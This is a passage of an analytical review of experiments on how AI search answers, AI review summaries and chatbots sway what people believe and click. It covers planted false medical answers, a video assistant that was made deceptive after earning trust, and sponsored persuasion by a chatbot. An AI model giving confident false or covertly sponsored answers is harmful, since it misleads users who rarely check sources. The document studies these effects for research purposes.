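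The model wrote a new text for each search, so the result does not depend on a few unusually persuasive passages, a weakness of the raw-milk experiment. But participants who never searched for a direct answer may have seen an honest summary. The study therefore measures the effect of having the manipulated feature on the page, which may be smaller than the effect of reading the false claim. The researchers asked for an answer only after the search, so they could compare the groups but not count how many people changed their minds.

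### From 34 wrong answers in a hundred to 57

| Results page | Correct answers | Wrong answers per 100 people | Confidence (1 to 7) | Opened at least one result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links only | 65.9% | 34 | 5.33 | 85.2% |
| Wrong AI answer above the links | 43.2% | 57 | 5.27 | 64.2% |
| Wrong AI answer and chat assistant | 52.2% | 48 | 5.08 | 42.4% |

About 23 more people per hundred answered incorrectly with the wrong AI answer than with links alone, which is about a third of those who would otherwise have been right. The groups were small, so the true increase could be anywhere from 8 to 37 per hundred.

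Bink and colleagues report the effect as an odds ratio of 0.26 (p < 0.001), but the percentages in the table give 0.39, a weaker effect. The published ratio is lower because it compares people who had the same question, and the questions varied widely in difficulty. Across all three groups, 89.4% of people were right about melatonin, 41.7% about antioxidants and 32.6% about traction. Combining easy and hard questions moves an odds ratio closer to 1, even if the AI answer changes the odds by the same factor on each question.

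The published regression makes it possible to estimate what a ratio of 0.26 means for each question:

| Question | Right answer, according to the study | Estimated share correct, links only | Estimated share correct, wrong AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antioxidants for subfertility | no | 57% | 26% |
| Traction for back pain | no | 47% | 19% |
| Melatonin for jet lag | yes | 95% | 83% |

These estimates assume that the AI answer had the same odds ratio on every question. They do reproduce the overall percentages closely.

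### When the links agree with the false answer

Of the 120 wrong answers participants gave, 111 were about antioxidants or traction. Only nine of the 85 people asked about melatonin answered wrongly. If random assignment spread the questions evenly, about 56 of those 85 had a wrong AI answer on their page, so at most one in six of them followed it.

Prior knowledge does not seem to explain this. In a pilot for the 2022 answer-box study, only five of 28 people thought that melatonin helped with jet lag. The links are a more likely explanation. Bink and colleagues used a language model to sort the extracts on each results page and found that about 40% gave only a "yes" answer, while 19% gave only a "no". People also preferred the "yes" extracts, which received 93 of the 96 first clicks on extracts that gave only one side.

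If that pattern held for each question, the links on antioxidants and traction leaned towards the same wrong answer as the AI, while the links on melatonin contradicted it. A false AI answer would then mislead people most when the links below seem to confirm it, and an attacker who has planted several pages would try to create that situation. This is an inference from the totals, and testing it would require an experiment that deliberately varies the links.

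The researchers' answer key holds up on traction and melatonin but is less certain on antioxidants. Cochrane's *Traction for low-back pain* says traction has little or no effect, and Cochrane's *Melatonin for the prevention and treatment of jet lag* calls melatonin "remarkably effective". But Cochrane's *Vitamins and minerals for subfertility in women* now says antioxidants may help, though the evidence is weak. It estimates that 24 to 36 of every 100 women taking them would have a baby, compared with 20 of every 100 who do not. Answering "yes" was therefore not plainly wrong, and this question accounts for 49 of the 120 answers marked wrong. Because the same key applied to everyone, the gap between the groups is still good evidence that people followed the AI answer. It is weaker evidence of how many people came away believing something false.

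### Who opened a page, and whether it helped

With links only, 85.2% of people opened at least one result. With the AI answer above the links, 64.2% did, and with the assistant as well, 42.4%.

Bink and colleagues nevertheless report no significant difference in the number of pages people viewed. Their averages (2.00, 1.88 and 1.62 pages) appear to leave out everyone who opened nothing, because multiplying each average by the number of people in that group who opened a page and adding the results gives 311 clicks, the total the paper reports. Counting everybody, the averages are 1.70 pages with links only, 1.21 with the AI answer and 0.68 with the assistant. The AI answer cut page visits by 29%, somewhat less than the 39.8% fall in clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured in a field experiment (*AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*).

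People who opened a result were right 62.0% of the time, and those who opened none were right 40.0% of the time. This gap doesn't show that opening a page protects people from a wrong AI answer, because participants were not randomly assigned to open one. Careful people may be both more likely to click and more likely to reason well. Also, 82 of the 95 people who opened nothing had a wrong AI answer on their screen, while nearly half of those who opened something had seen only links. Even if clicking had no effect, this imbalance would produce about 4 points of the 22-point gap.

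Even if clicking caused the whole 22-point gap, the drop in clicking would explain little of the harm. The AI answer reduced the share of people who opened a page by 21 points, and 21% of 22 is less than 5 points, out of a total loss of 23. Most of the harm must have another cause, presumably that people read the false answer and accepted it, whether or not they then opened a page. The assistant group's results are consistent with this, since that group opened the fewest pages and still got more answers right than the group with the AI answer alone.

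### A coach that would not give the answer

The chat assistant introduced itself as a "Digital Literacy Copilot". It ran on the same Gemini model as the AI answer, with instructions to help people judge information without telling them what was true. The researchers based its advice on lateral reading, leaving a page to see what other sources say about it, and on a checklist called SIFT (stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, trace claims to their origin). The assistant had no access to participants' searches, their clicks or the AI answer, so it could not warn them that the claim at the top of the page was false.

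Of the 92 people in the group, 89 sent the assistant at least one message. Conversations averaged about five exchanges and three minutes, in a study the researchers expected to take seven minutes. In 92% of cases, people talked to the assistant before they searched, so most of the coaching came before they had seen the answer it was supposed to help them question.

Many people typed in the medical question wanting an answer, but the assistant asked them questions instead. One complained that it "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results", and another told it, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Several compared it unfavourably with Google or ChatGPT, and some seemed to believe it was running searches in the background. People who gave up after a single message had usually asked for the answer and not received it.

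Others liked being slowed down. One wrote that "it made me think rather than just searching without thinking", and some changed their search terms on its advice. But participants' existing ideas about how to check sources were not all sound. One took a secure web connection as a sign that a site was trustworthy, although fraudulent sites can have one too.

### Did the coaching protect anyone?

The assistant group was right 52.2% of the time, almost 14 points below the group that saw only links (odds ratio 0.49, p = 0.043). This result doesn't support Bink and colleagues' statement that the assistant group's performance "matched baseline levels", meaning the level of the links-only group. They suggest that the coaching may have offset the wrong AI answer.

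The researchers called this difference non-significant because they were testing four hypotheses and had divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by four, to 0.0125. This is a sound precaution against reporting chance effects, but it makes real differences easier to miss, and a non-significant result doesn't show that the two groups are the same. At the usual threshold, people with the assistant did significantly worse than people with links only. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.25, nearly as bad as the wrong AI answer on its own, to 0.98, or almost no harm.

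The more useful comparison is between the two groups that saw a wrong AI answer, since they differed only in whether they had the assistant. The group with the assistant did 9 points better, which would make up about two fifths of the loss. But the uncertainty runs from 6 points worse to 24 points better, so the assistant may have helped somewhat or not at all. Adjusting for the question would strengthen the case a little, though probably not enough to pass the study's own threshold. Detecting a real 9-point gain reliably would take about 480 people in each group, more than five times the study's group size.

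The paper also reports that longer conversations were associated with more correct answers, but the association was not significant (p = 0.105), and the analysis left out anyone who stopped after one message. Even a significant association would not show that the conversations helped, because people who stay for a long conversation about how to check sources are likely to be more patient than average.

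### Just as sure of the wrong answer

People who saw the wrong AI answer were on average about as confident as those who saw only links, although 57% of them were mistaken, against 34% of the links-only group. The AI answer lowered confidence by an estimated 0.08 points on the seven-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.4. Bink and colleagues suggest that the assistant made people more modest about what they knew, because their confidence was slightly lower, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.298).

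A larger experiment, reported in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Bassignana and colleagues, 2026), found the same thing with a different tool. In it, 917 people in the United States and Britain answered questions about three subjects, such as the 2025 robbery at the Louvre. Each of the three rounds had three questions and three YouTube videos, and each answer was in one of the videos. Some people had only the videos, while others also had a chat panel with an AI assistant that had processed the videos. For about a third of all participants, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds and then, without notice, gave confident false answers in the last.

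Among people who did not watch the part of the video with the answer, about 20% were right when the assistant was deceptive, 29 to 32 points lower than without an assistant. Among those who did watch it, the deceptive assistant lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. As with the people who opened web pages, participants chose whether to watch, so the difference between the groups partly reflects who they were. Combining the groups avoids this problem, and for the longer videos the published figures work out to roughly 75% correct without an assistant and 40% with the deceptive one.

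That is a bigger loss than in the search experiment, possibly because checking a video takes longer than glancing at the extracts below an AI answer, some of which may disagree with it. It may also have mattered that the participants had asked the assistant for the answer themselves, and that it had just been right for two rounds. Over those rounds, the share of long-video questions that people answered by asking the assistant, without watching the relevant part, rose from 38% to 54%. When the answers became false, that share fell only to 51%. A few people did become suspicious, and for the short videos, the share of questions on which people consulted the assistant and then watched the passage rose from 9% to 16%.

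Average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 whether people had no assistant, a helpful one or a deceptive one, so people who were deceived had no particular reason to check. Møller and colleagues point out that their result depends on the trust the assistant had earned beforehand. People bring similar trust to most real searches, because AI answers are usually right and they see many good ones before a manipulated one.

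The video experiment had no results page, though, and people saw an AI answer only when they asked for one. It adds to the evidence on reliance but not on position.

### The versions of the page that were missing

Nobody in the search experiment saw a correct AI answer, so the results don't show how much the feature helps when it is right, or how often it would have to be wrong before people were better off without it. A wrong AI answer lowered the share of right answers people gave by 23 points. If a correct one raised it by 5 points, the feature would do more harm than good once more than about 18% of its answers were wrong. If a correct one raised it by 15 points, as correct answer boxes did in the 2022 study, the threshold would be about 40%.

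Real error rates on health questions could fall on either side of the lower limit. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and got an AI answer to 96.4% of them. A language model then marked the answers against criteria that physicians had written for each question. For 2,065 of the answers, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of these answers made at least one such claim. But physicians had foreseen a mistake on these questions, and one bad detail in an answer of nearly 300 words is different from a wrong verdict. Of the 861 answers to which a general test for factual errors applied, 93.4% passed. Most of the accuracy points that the AI answers lost were for omissions, which a planted "yes" or "no" does not imitate.

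Without a correct AI answer, it is also unclear whether the chat assistant taught people to tell good answers from bad ones or only to doubt whatever was at the top. Like the general warning that Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested, an assistant that can't identify which claims are true could make people doubt accurate results too.

Everyone who saw the wrong AI answer saw it at the top of the page. The 23-point loss therefore combines the effect of the answer's presence with any effect of its position, and the study's data cannot separate the two. Adding a fourth group of about 80 people, who saw the same answer halfway down the links, would not have solved this. With groups of that size, the researchers could have reliably detected only a difference of about 22 points or more, which is nearly the whole effect.

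## Showing an AI summary before or after the reviews it summarises

In *First Impressions*, Claire Wang and four colleagues at the University of Illinois used a shopping task to test whether an AI summary has more influence when people read it first. Amazon shows an AI summary headed "Customers say" above its reviews, much as Google shows an AI answer above its links. The researchers recruited 278 American adults through Prolific to judge four Amazon products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and a box of bin bags.

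### Three ratings for each product

Participants imagined that a friend had asked them to buy the product. They rated, on five-point scales, how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. They did this after reading the seller's description, again after reading either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. A random draw decided whether a participant saw the summary or the reviews first, and that order held for all four products.

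The researchers took the favourable reviews from Amazon's top-ranked four- and five-star reviews and the unfavourable ones from its top-ranked one- and two-star reviews. For the summaries, they edited Amazon's own text by hand and reversed its judgements. In the favourable camera summary, customers praise the picture quality and find the autofocus faster than another model's, while in the unfavourable one they complain about the picture quality and find the autofocus slow. Both versions cover the same features in the same order, so any difference in readers' responses comes from the verdicts.

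Across the four products, each participant saw every combination of favourable and unfavourable summaries and reviews, so the summary contradicted the reviews for two of them. This is similar to seeing a poisoned AI answer above honest links on a search page.

The researchers measured how far each source moved a person towards its own verdict:

movement = (rating after − rating before) × v

Here v is +1 for a favourable source and −1 for an unfavourable one. If someone gives the camera 4 points after reading the description and 2 after reading an unfavourable summary, they have moved (2 − 4) × (−1) = 2 points towards the summary.

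### What the summary gained by coming first

A summary moved attitudes by about 0.39 points when people saw it after the reviews and by 0.89 points when they saw it before them. It moved the likelihood of buying by 0.38 and 0.82 points, respectively. The reviews moved people by roughly one point whether they came before or after the summary.

The team predicted in its registered plan that people would lean towards whichever source they saw first. The coefficient it chose to test this is positive (0.25 points, p < 0.001), but it is a poor test because it pools movement towards the summary with movement towards the reviews. If both sources had gained half a point from coming first, the summary's gain in one group would have cancelled the reviews' loss, and the coefficient would have been zero. The actual value fits a half-point gain for the summary and no gain for the reviews: (0.50 + 0)/2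 = 0.25.

The claim about summaries therefore rests on a model of the summary ratings alone, which the researchers built mainly to compare favourable and unfavourable summaries, and on a breakdown by source, which they describe as exploratory. The half-point gain is nearly eight times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Some of that gain arises because a second source that agrees with the first can change a person's rating less. Someone who has read four angry reviews and given the product 2 points can lower the rating by only one more point, and an unfavourable summary gives them no new reason to do so.

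### Reviews that contradicted the summary

When the AI summary conflicted with the reviews, people sided with the reviews, though the researchers had expected them to side with the summary. Reviews moved attitudes 0.67 points further when they contradicted the summary than when they agreed with it. Summaries moved attitudes only 0.08 points further when they contradicted the reviews than when they agreed with them. Contradictory reviews left 22.5% of attitude ratings unchanged, while contradictory summaries left 46.2% unchanged.

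These averages include people who had not yet seen the other source and so could not have reacted to a contradiction. If half the participants saw each order, the effect of a contradiction on those who had seen both sources must be about twice as large. Applying this to the published coefficients gives approximate figures for each situation:

| Source | Read first | Read second, agreeing with the first | Read second, contradicting the first |
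|---|---|---|---|
| AI summary | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Four reviews | 1.05 | 0.38 | 1.73 |

The table also gives an estimate of how much of the summary's influence remained at the end. Suppose one person starts with a favourable summary and another with an unfavourable one, which leaves them about 1.8 points apart. Both then read the same reviews, which contradict one of the summaries. The person who saw that summary moves about 1.35 points further than the other, so the gap shrinks to about 0.4 points. If they had read the reviews first and the opposing summaries last, they would have finished about 0.8 points apart.

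By this estimate, a summary shown first influenced the final rating no more than one shown last, and perhaps less. The difference between 0.4 and 0.8 could be due to chance. The figures for buying are almost the same, but they come from the same people, so they are not independent evidence. *First Impressions* does not report final ratings by order, and those ratings would settle the matter. Its abstract states that the first source "anchored judgment", but the published numbers show that the first impression mostly faded once people had read the reviews.

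It is less clear why the reviews had so much influence. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI," but the reviews were also longer and more vivid than the summary. In one, a photographer says the camera's shutter jammed during a paid session, forcing a full refund. The experiment can't separate the effect of a human source from the effect of a detailed story.

Asking for a rating at every stage might also have favoured whatever came last, but this probably does not explain the correction in the shopping experiment. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) gave 159 people the evidence in a fictional criminal case. Those who judged the defendant after each of eight pieces of evidence put the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% when it came first. Those who judged only after hearing all four pieces from each side showed no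 reliable order effect. The shopping experiment is closer to this second design, because people rated the product once after all four reviews.

*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports an experiment in which later evidence weighed more when the pieces conflicted, especially when they were far apart. This effect may have given the reviews more influence when they came second. It added much less to the influence of the summary, which moved people by only about half a point when it contradicted reviews they had just read.

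### Bad news at the top

Unfavourable summaries moved people much further than favourable ones, and they gained far more from coming first:

| Summary | Seen after the reviews | Seen before the reviews | Gain from coming first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 0.62 | 1.48 | 0.87 |
| Favourable | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The gain for favourable summaries is small enough to be chance, so nearly all of the placement effect comes from unfavourable ones. The unfavourable summaries weren't unusually harsh. Those for the bin bags, the leash and the changing table all described customers as divided on some points, while the favourable summaries of the same products contained only praise.

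The limits of the scale may explain much of this. People gave their first rating after reading the seller's description, and many of those ratings were probably near the top. Someone who first rates a product 4 out of 5 can raise that rating by only one point but lower it by three.

Shoppers may seldom see summaries this negative. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 American hotels with 96,630 customer reviews. On a scale from −1 to +1, positive tone averaged 0.94 in the summaries and 0.71 in the reviews, and the gap was largest for poorly rated hotels and those with few reviews. Some of this gap could come from the averaging. A few furious reviews sharply lower the average for a hotel with mostly glowing ones, while a fair summary would still read as praise.

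### Reliance that people did not recognise

After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. The reviews had an average rank of 1.33, where 1 is best, compared with 2.31 for the seller's description and 2.36 for the summary. In about 28% of cases, the summary had influenced a participant more than the reviews had, even though that participant ranked the reviews as more helpful. The reverse happened in about 5% of cases. Wang and the other researchers use the term "unrecognised reliance" for when people follow a source without noticing how much it has influenced them.

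The 28% is probably too high. Suppose an unfavourable summary lowers someone's rating from 4 to 2, and the reviews then repeat the same complaints, so the rating stays at 2. The measure attributes two points of movement to the summary and none to the reviews, but that person could reasonably call the reviews more helpful because they supplied the evidence for the verdict. The imbalance between the two kinds of mistake is also partly due to the rankings themselves. People ranked the summary above the reviews only 15.6% of the time, so they could rarely have overrated it.

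People were also somewhat aware of the influence. They tended to rank a source higher when it had influenced them more, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2 to 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match). This part of the analysis was exploratory and not planned in advance.

Even a smaller figure would be a problem for warnings that only urge people to be sceptical of AI. These participants rated the summary as less useful than the reviews but were still influenced by it, so a notice that AI can make mistakes would mostly repeat what they already believed. The researchers suggest showing people afterwards which source had influenced them, but they did not test this.

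Two experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with 2,582 people in all, also support the worry. An AI tool suggested slanted wording as participants wrote about public issues. Their opinions moved towards the tool's side, and most did not notice the slant or its influence. Warning them about the bias before or after they used the tool did not reduce the effect.

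Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked one title in five as sponsored. When a chatbot tried to persuade people to choose sponsored titles, 61.2% chose one. When participants were also warned and saw "Sponsored" labels, 55.5% did, a difference that could be due to chance. When sponsored titles were only placed near the top of ordinary search results, 22.4% chose one, about what random picking would produce. The placement result may not apply to AI summaries, though, because people have their own tastes in books and a title high in a list comes without the arguments a summary contains.

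People may recognise a bad source and still follow it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants often noticed an adviser's poor record when asked to rate it but did not rely on it any less. Even those who did rely on it less were unsure whether the AI's false claims were honest mistakes or deliberate. Someone who takes a manipulated answer for an honest mistake may distrust that one answer without wondering who benefits from it.

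Warnings can work when they are more specific, as the banners naming the favoured candidate did in the election experiments.

### Shoppers who stop at the summary

Everyone in the shopping experiment had to read both the summary and the reviews before giving a final rating. On real pages, people can stop after the summary, and most searchers rarely read on. Those who stop keep the full 0.89-point shift because they never read the reviews that could undo it. The top position may therefore cause harm mainly by affecting what people read, as it seems to have done with ordinary links.

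*When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025), a field study of the travel site Trip.com, found that an AI summary feature raised purchases and shifted users from reading detailed reviews to looking at more hotels. In a smaller experiment by Abeer Alessa and colleagues, about 84% of people who read only favourable summaries would buy the product, against 52% of those who read only the original reviews, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. The experiment had just 70 participants, so the size of that gap is uncertain. The result does not conflict with the Illinois experiment, in which the reviews had more influence, because nobody in Alessa's study read a summary and then checked it against the reviews.

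The correction also depended on honest reviews. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, argue that Amazon's summaries give fake reviews too much weight. The summaries pick out themes that recur across reviews, and fake reviews resemble one another more than genuine ones do. A seller's fake reviews could therefore influence the summary out of proportion to their number, and a shopper who scrolled down to check it might find the same fakes.

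The shopping task also differed from search in ways that affect how far these results apply. The reviews were in full view, whereas a searcher has to open a link to read more than a short extract. Participants chose bin bags for an imaginary friend, with no money at stake. A person who has read four complaints about a leash can judge whether the summary above them is fair, but someone who has read four medical web pages may not be able to, as the low scores for spotting accurate results in the answer-box study suggest.

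## Hiding AI Overviews from real Google users

The Pew Research Center's browsing data give some idea of how often Google users stop at an AI Overview and how often they open a website. Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University removed the Overviews from some people's screens.

### What people in the Pew panel did next

Chapekis and colleagues had a record of 91,121 visits to Google results pages in March 2025. The record listed the address of every page people opened but not what was on their screens, so in April the researchers reran the searches to see which ones brought up an AI Overview.

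| What people did next | Page with an Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% is approximate. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), the researchers counted a click on a link that appeared in both the Overview and the results as a click on the Overview, which inflates the figure. They checked only the first three cited sources, which lowers it. Even if the true figure were 3%, very few people would be opening the pages behind an answer, where they might discover that a claim comes from a forum comment.

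Rerunning the searches weeks later probably put some pages in the wrong group. Such errors usually make two groups look more alike, so the real gap may be wider.

The bigger problem is that the two columns contain different kinds of search. Overviews appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who wants to know how tall giraffes grow needs a single number and might click nothing even without an Overview. When Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits, the odds of clicking were still roughly half as high with an Overview. But they could not adjust for what each person wanted, and they say their data cannot show that Overviews caused the difference.

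### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Another approach is to compare clicks before and after Overviews arrived, but the estimates vary widely. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, associated Overviews with a 34.5% fall in clicks on top-ranking pages in April 2025 and a 58% fall in February 2026, according to PPC Land. Over the same years, people moved some searches to chatbots and Google kept changing its results pages, and either could have reduced clicks.

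Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared the English Wikipedia with the German and French editions, whose readers mostly lived where Overviews were not yet part of ordinary search. This comparison cancels out any change that affected all three editions equally. But if English speakers took up ChatGPT faster than German speakers, the resulting difference in traffic would still look like an effect of Overviews.

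### An extension that removed the Overview

Agarwal and Sen ran their experiment in January and February 2026. They recruited American desktop users on Prolific whose main search engine was Google and whose only browser was Chrome. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 entered the study. The researchers excluded 19 people who rated search results for Google because their searches were not typical, PPC Land reports.

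Each participant installed a browser extension that randomly assigned them to a group. For 396 people, Google looked the same as usual. For 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the links up. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, for every query.

The extension recorded when Google supplied an Overview, even if the extension then hid it, so the researchers could compare only the searches that triggered one in each group. Google supplied one for about 41% of the 68,089 searches in the first two groups. Both groups searched in the same weeks with the same version of Google, and random assignment made them similar in age, habits and attitudes to AI. A new chatbot or a change in Google's ranking would have affected both equally, so any difference in clicks beyond chance must come from the Overview.

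As a check, the two groups should click about equally often on searches that triggered no Overview, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. An April draft of Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026) reports similar rates there, 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search. After two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups' conditions. Sen says in an interview with Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that about 60% of participants had kept the extension and that hiding Overviews again raised clicks.

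Participants were also unlikely to have changed their behaviour to suit the researchers. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change to Google or were unsure. In *No Cure Without Evidence?*, Radsch (2026) recalls Sen saying that only one participant guessed the study was about AI Overviews.

### Four clicks in ten

The revised version of *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that, where an Overview appeared, it cut clicks to websites, excluding advertisements, by 39.8% and raised the number of searches that ended without such a click by 34.5%.

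| Searches that triggered an Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no click to a website | 73% | 54% |

The 34.5% is a relative increase. The share of searches that ended without a click rose by 19 percentage points. More than half of the searches ended without a click even when the Overview was hidden.

The 39.8% loss of clicks applies only to searches that triggered an Overview. Across all searches, the loss is about 0.10 clicks per search, or roughly a sixth. It was concentrated in searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. For searches aimed at a particular website or a purchase, the effect was not distinguishable from zero, but there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

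The experiment roughly supports Pew's simpler comparison. The share of searches that led to a click was 41% lower with an Overview in the experiment (27% against 46%) and 47% lower in the Pew data (8% against 15%). The absolute levels differ partly because the extension logged clicks directly, while Pew had to infer them from the next address visited.

Clicks on ads did not change measurably, but they were so rare (about two per hundred searches in the April draft) that the study could have missed a small effect. The number of searches per person did not change significantly either, but the margin of error is wide, from about 12 fewer searches over two weeks with Overviews to about 22 more. Counting clicks per person avoids this uncertainty. Over the two weeks, searches that triggered an Overview led to about 16 website visits per person when it was shown and 23.5 when it was hidden.

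### Satisfied either way

At the end of the study, people rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. The two groups' average ratings were almost identical, at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal cautions in the interview that people rated two weeks of searching from memory, so they may have forgotten small conveniences.

Ratings in the AI Mode group were about a point lower, so the survey could detect a large change. That group also made fewer clicks per search, 0.36 against 0.53 for people using Google as usual. Agarwal and Sen treat these figures as exploratory because many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found a way round it. Those who stayed probably disliked AI Mode less than those who left, so the true drop in satisfaction may be larger.

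These ratings don't measure whether the answers were right, because a person who believes a false answer has no reason to be dissatisfied until they find out it is false.

### The loss came from Overviews at the top

Google put more than 87% of the Overviews above all the ordinary links. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, had registered a plan to compare these with Overviews further down before they had any results, so they did not pick the comparison afterwards because it looked striking. The April draft gives the averages:

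| Where Google placed the Overview | Clicks per search, shown | Clicks per search, hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Above all the links | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Lower on the page | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Hiding an AI Overview at the top of the search page raised clicks by 88%, and the revised paper reports the same increase. Hiding one lower on the page made no difference to clicks.

The extension decided at random whether a person saw Overviews, but Google decided where each one went. Each row of the table is therefore a fair experiment on its own. Overviews reduce clicks on searches where Google puts them at the top, but do not measurably reduce clicks on searches where Google puts them lower. The difference between the rows does not measure the effect of position, because the rows contain different searches.

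The column for hidden Overviews gives a hint of this, since people still clicked somewhat more in the searches in the second row (0.69 against 0.60) with no Overview on the screen. Google may put an Overview lower when the person probably wants an ordinary link, such as a bank's home page. People would then click that link wherever the Overview appeared, and moving the Overview to the top might change little. The weak effects for searches aimed at a particular website fit this explanation, but the researchers do not report how query type and position overlap.

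Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that only random placement could isolate the effect of position, but they write in their draft that Overviews affect behaviour only in the most prominent spot, which goes beyond their evidence. They could probably have tested position by having the extension move the Overview below the third link for a random group instead of deleting it. In the interview, Agarwal suggests a less prominent position as a possible remedy but says the paper does not examine it.

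With an Overview at the top, the first ordinary link lost the most clicks, falling from 0.23 to 0.12 per search, mainly because it had the most to begin with. The second link (0.09 to 0.04) and the third (0.05 to 0.02) lost at least as large a share of their clicks. If people were skipping the first link because they had already read its contents in the Overview, the lower links should have lost a smaller share. It seems more likely that many people read the Overview and stopped there.

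Links inside the Overview made up for little of the loss. According to Radsch, they received about 7% of the clicks on these searches, or two to three clicks per hundred searches. That is somewhat more than Pew's 1% but still very few.

### Google's answer

Google dismissed the Pew study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reports. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, gave a fuller reply in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025). She wrote that total clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits from which people do not quickly click back. Reid later argued that Overviews mainly remove "bounce clicks", in which someone finds a fact and leaves at once, according to Search Engine Journal.

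The claim about total clicks is consistent with the experiment. If people search more every year, total clicks can hold steady while Overviews keep them lower than they would otherwise be. Before-and-after totals cannot measure that missing traffic, and the experiment measures it only for two weeks and one group of desktop users.

The claim about bounce clicks is easier to check. If Overviews removed only quick, useless visits, hiding them would bring those visits back, and the average visit in that group would look worse. The returning clicks would make up about 40% of the group's clicks on these searches (0.25 out of 0.62), so the change should be obvious. PPC Land reports that the researchers compared back-button use, the number of visits under ten seconds with no further activity, and time spent on the page, and found no meaningful differences between the groups.

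This is good evidence against the strong version of Google's claim, but it does not rule out a difference in something the extension could not record, such as purchases. Sen also acknowledges that Google may be measuring something else on a much larger sample. There were too few clicks on links inside Overviews to judge them separately.

In July 2026 Google's Nick Fox said that AI features in Search were sending "billions of clicks to websites every week" (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google*, 2026). Without an exact number of clicks, or the number of times people saw those features, it is hard to tell how often people click.

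On 1 December 2026, Google began adding clicks from AI features to its reports for site owners. It said that half of the sites that appear in those features every day get a higher click rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, checked several sites and usually found a lower click rate in AI features. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, reported another check of ten sites, in which the click rate from AI features was less than half the rate from web search. Neither set of sites is a fair sample of the web. Wilson-Beales also points out that the reports cannot show how much traffic the AI features have displaced, because they do not record the clicks that people would have made without those features.

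### What fewer clicks mean for a planted falsehood

If a false claim appears in the Overview on 100 searches like those in the experiment, about 27 of them will lead to a website, compared with about 46 without the Overview. The Overview therefore removes the chance of reading a contradicting page in about 19 searches. In about 54, the person would not have opened a website even without the Overview.

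Some of those 19 lost visits would not have corrected the reader, because the page repeated the claim or did not mention it. Lost clicks probably add to the harm from a poisoned answer without being its main cause, as in the Regensburg experiment with wrong medical answers.

People can also learn from results they never open. The short extract under a link may contradict a false Overview or repeat its claim. Agarwal and Sen did not ask people what they had concluded from their searches or check whether those conclusions were true, so their experiment cannot show whether seeing Overviews left people better or worse informed. Most Overviews are accurate, and people who read an accurate one lose little by not clicking a link.

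Overviews lower on the page showed no effect on clicks, but they could still be harmful, because someone can believe a claim halfway down the page and open as many links as usual. In the raw-milk experiment, an AI answer in the middle of the page kept more than half of its influence on attitudes.

In the April draft, Overviews reduced clicks by about 0.28 per search among people comfortable using AI tools for information, compared with 0.15 among everyone else. The reduction was also larger among people over 37 than among younger people (0.32 versus 0.18). These groups may be especially exposed to manipulated answers, although they may also be better at judging when an answer needs checking.

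The extension worked only in desktop Chrome, so the sample leaves out phones. Radsch expects the loss of clicks to be greater on phones, which is plausible because an Overview fills more of a small screen.

A similar experiment could measure accuracy without planting manipulated content. Overviews already make mistakes, so researchers could hide them at random, give people factual questions to look up and score their answers. Comparing the groups on questions the Overview got wrong would show how many people follow a false answer when they are free to click on anything.

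## Source links, confidence highlighting and collapsed answers

Hiding the AI answer removes correct answers as well as false ones. Search companies can instead keep the answer on the page and add source links, colour doubtful sentences, or show only part of the text until the reader clicks a button. These features can protect people from a planted falsehood only if people respond to them differently when the answer is wrong than when it is right.

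### Nine answers, six displays

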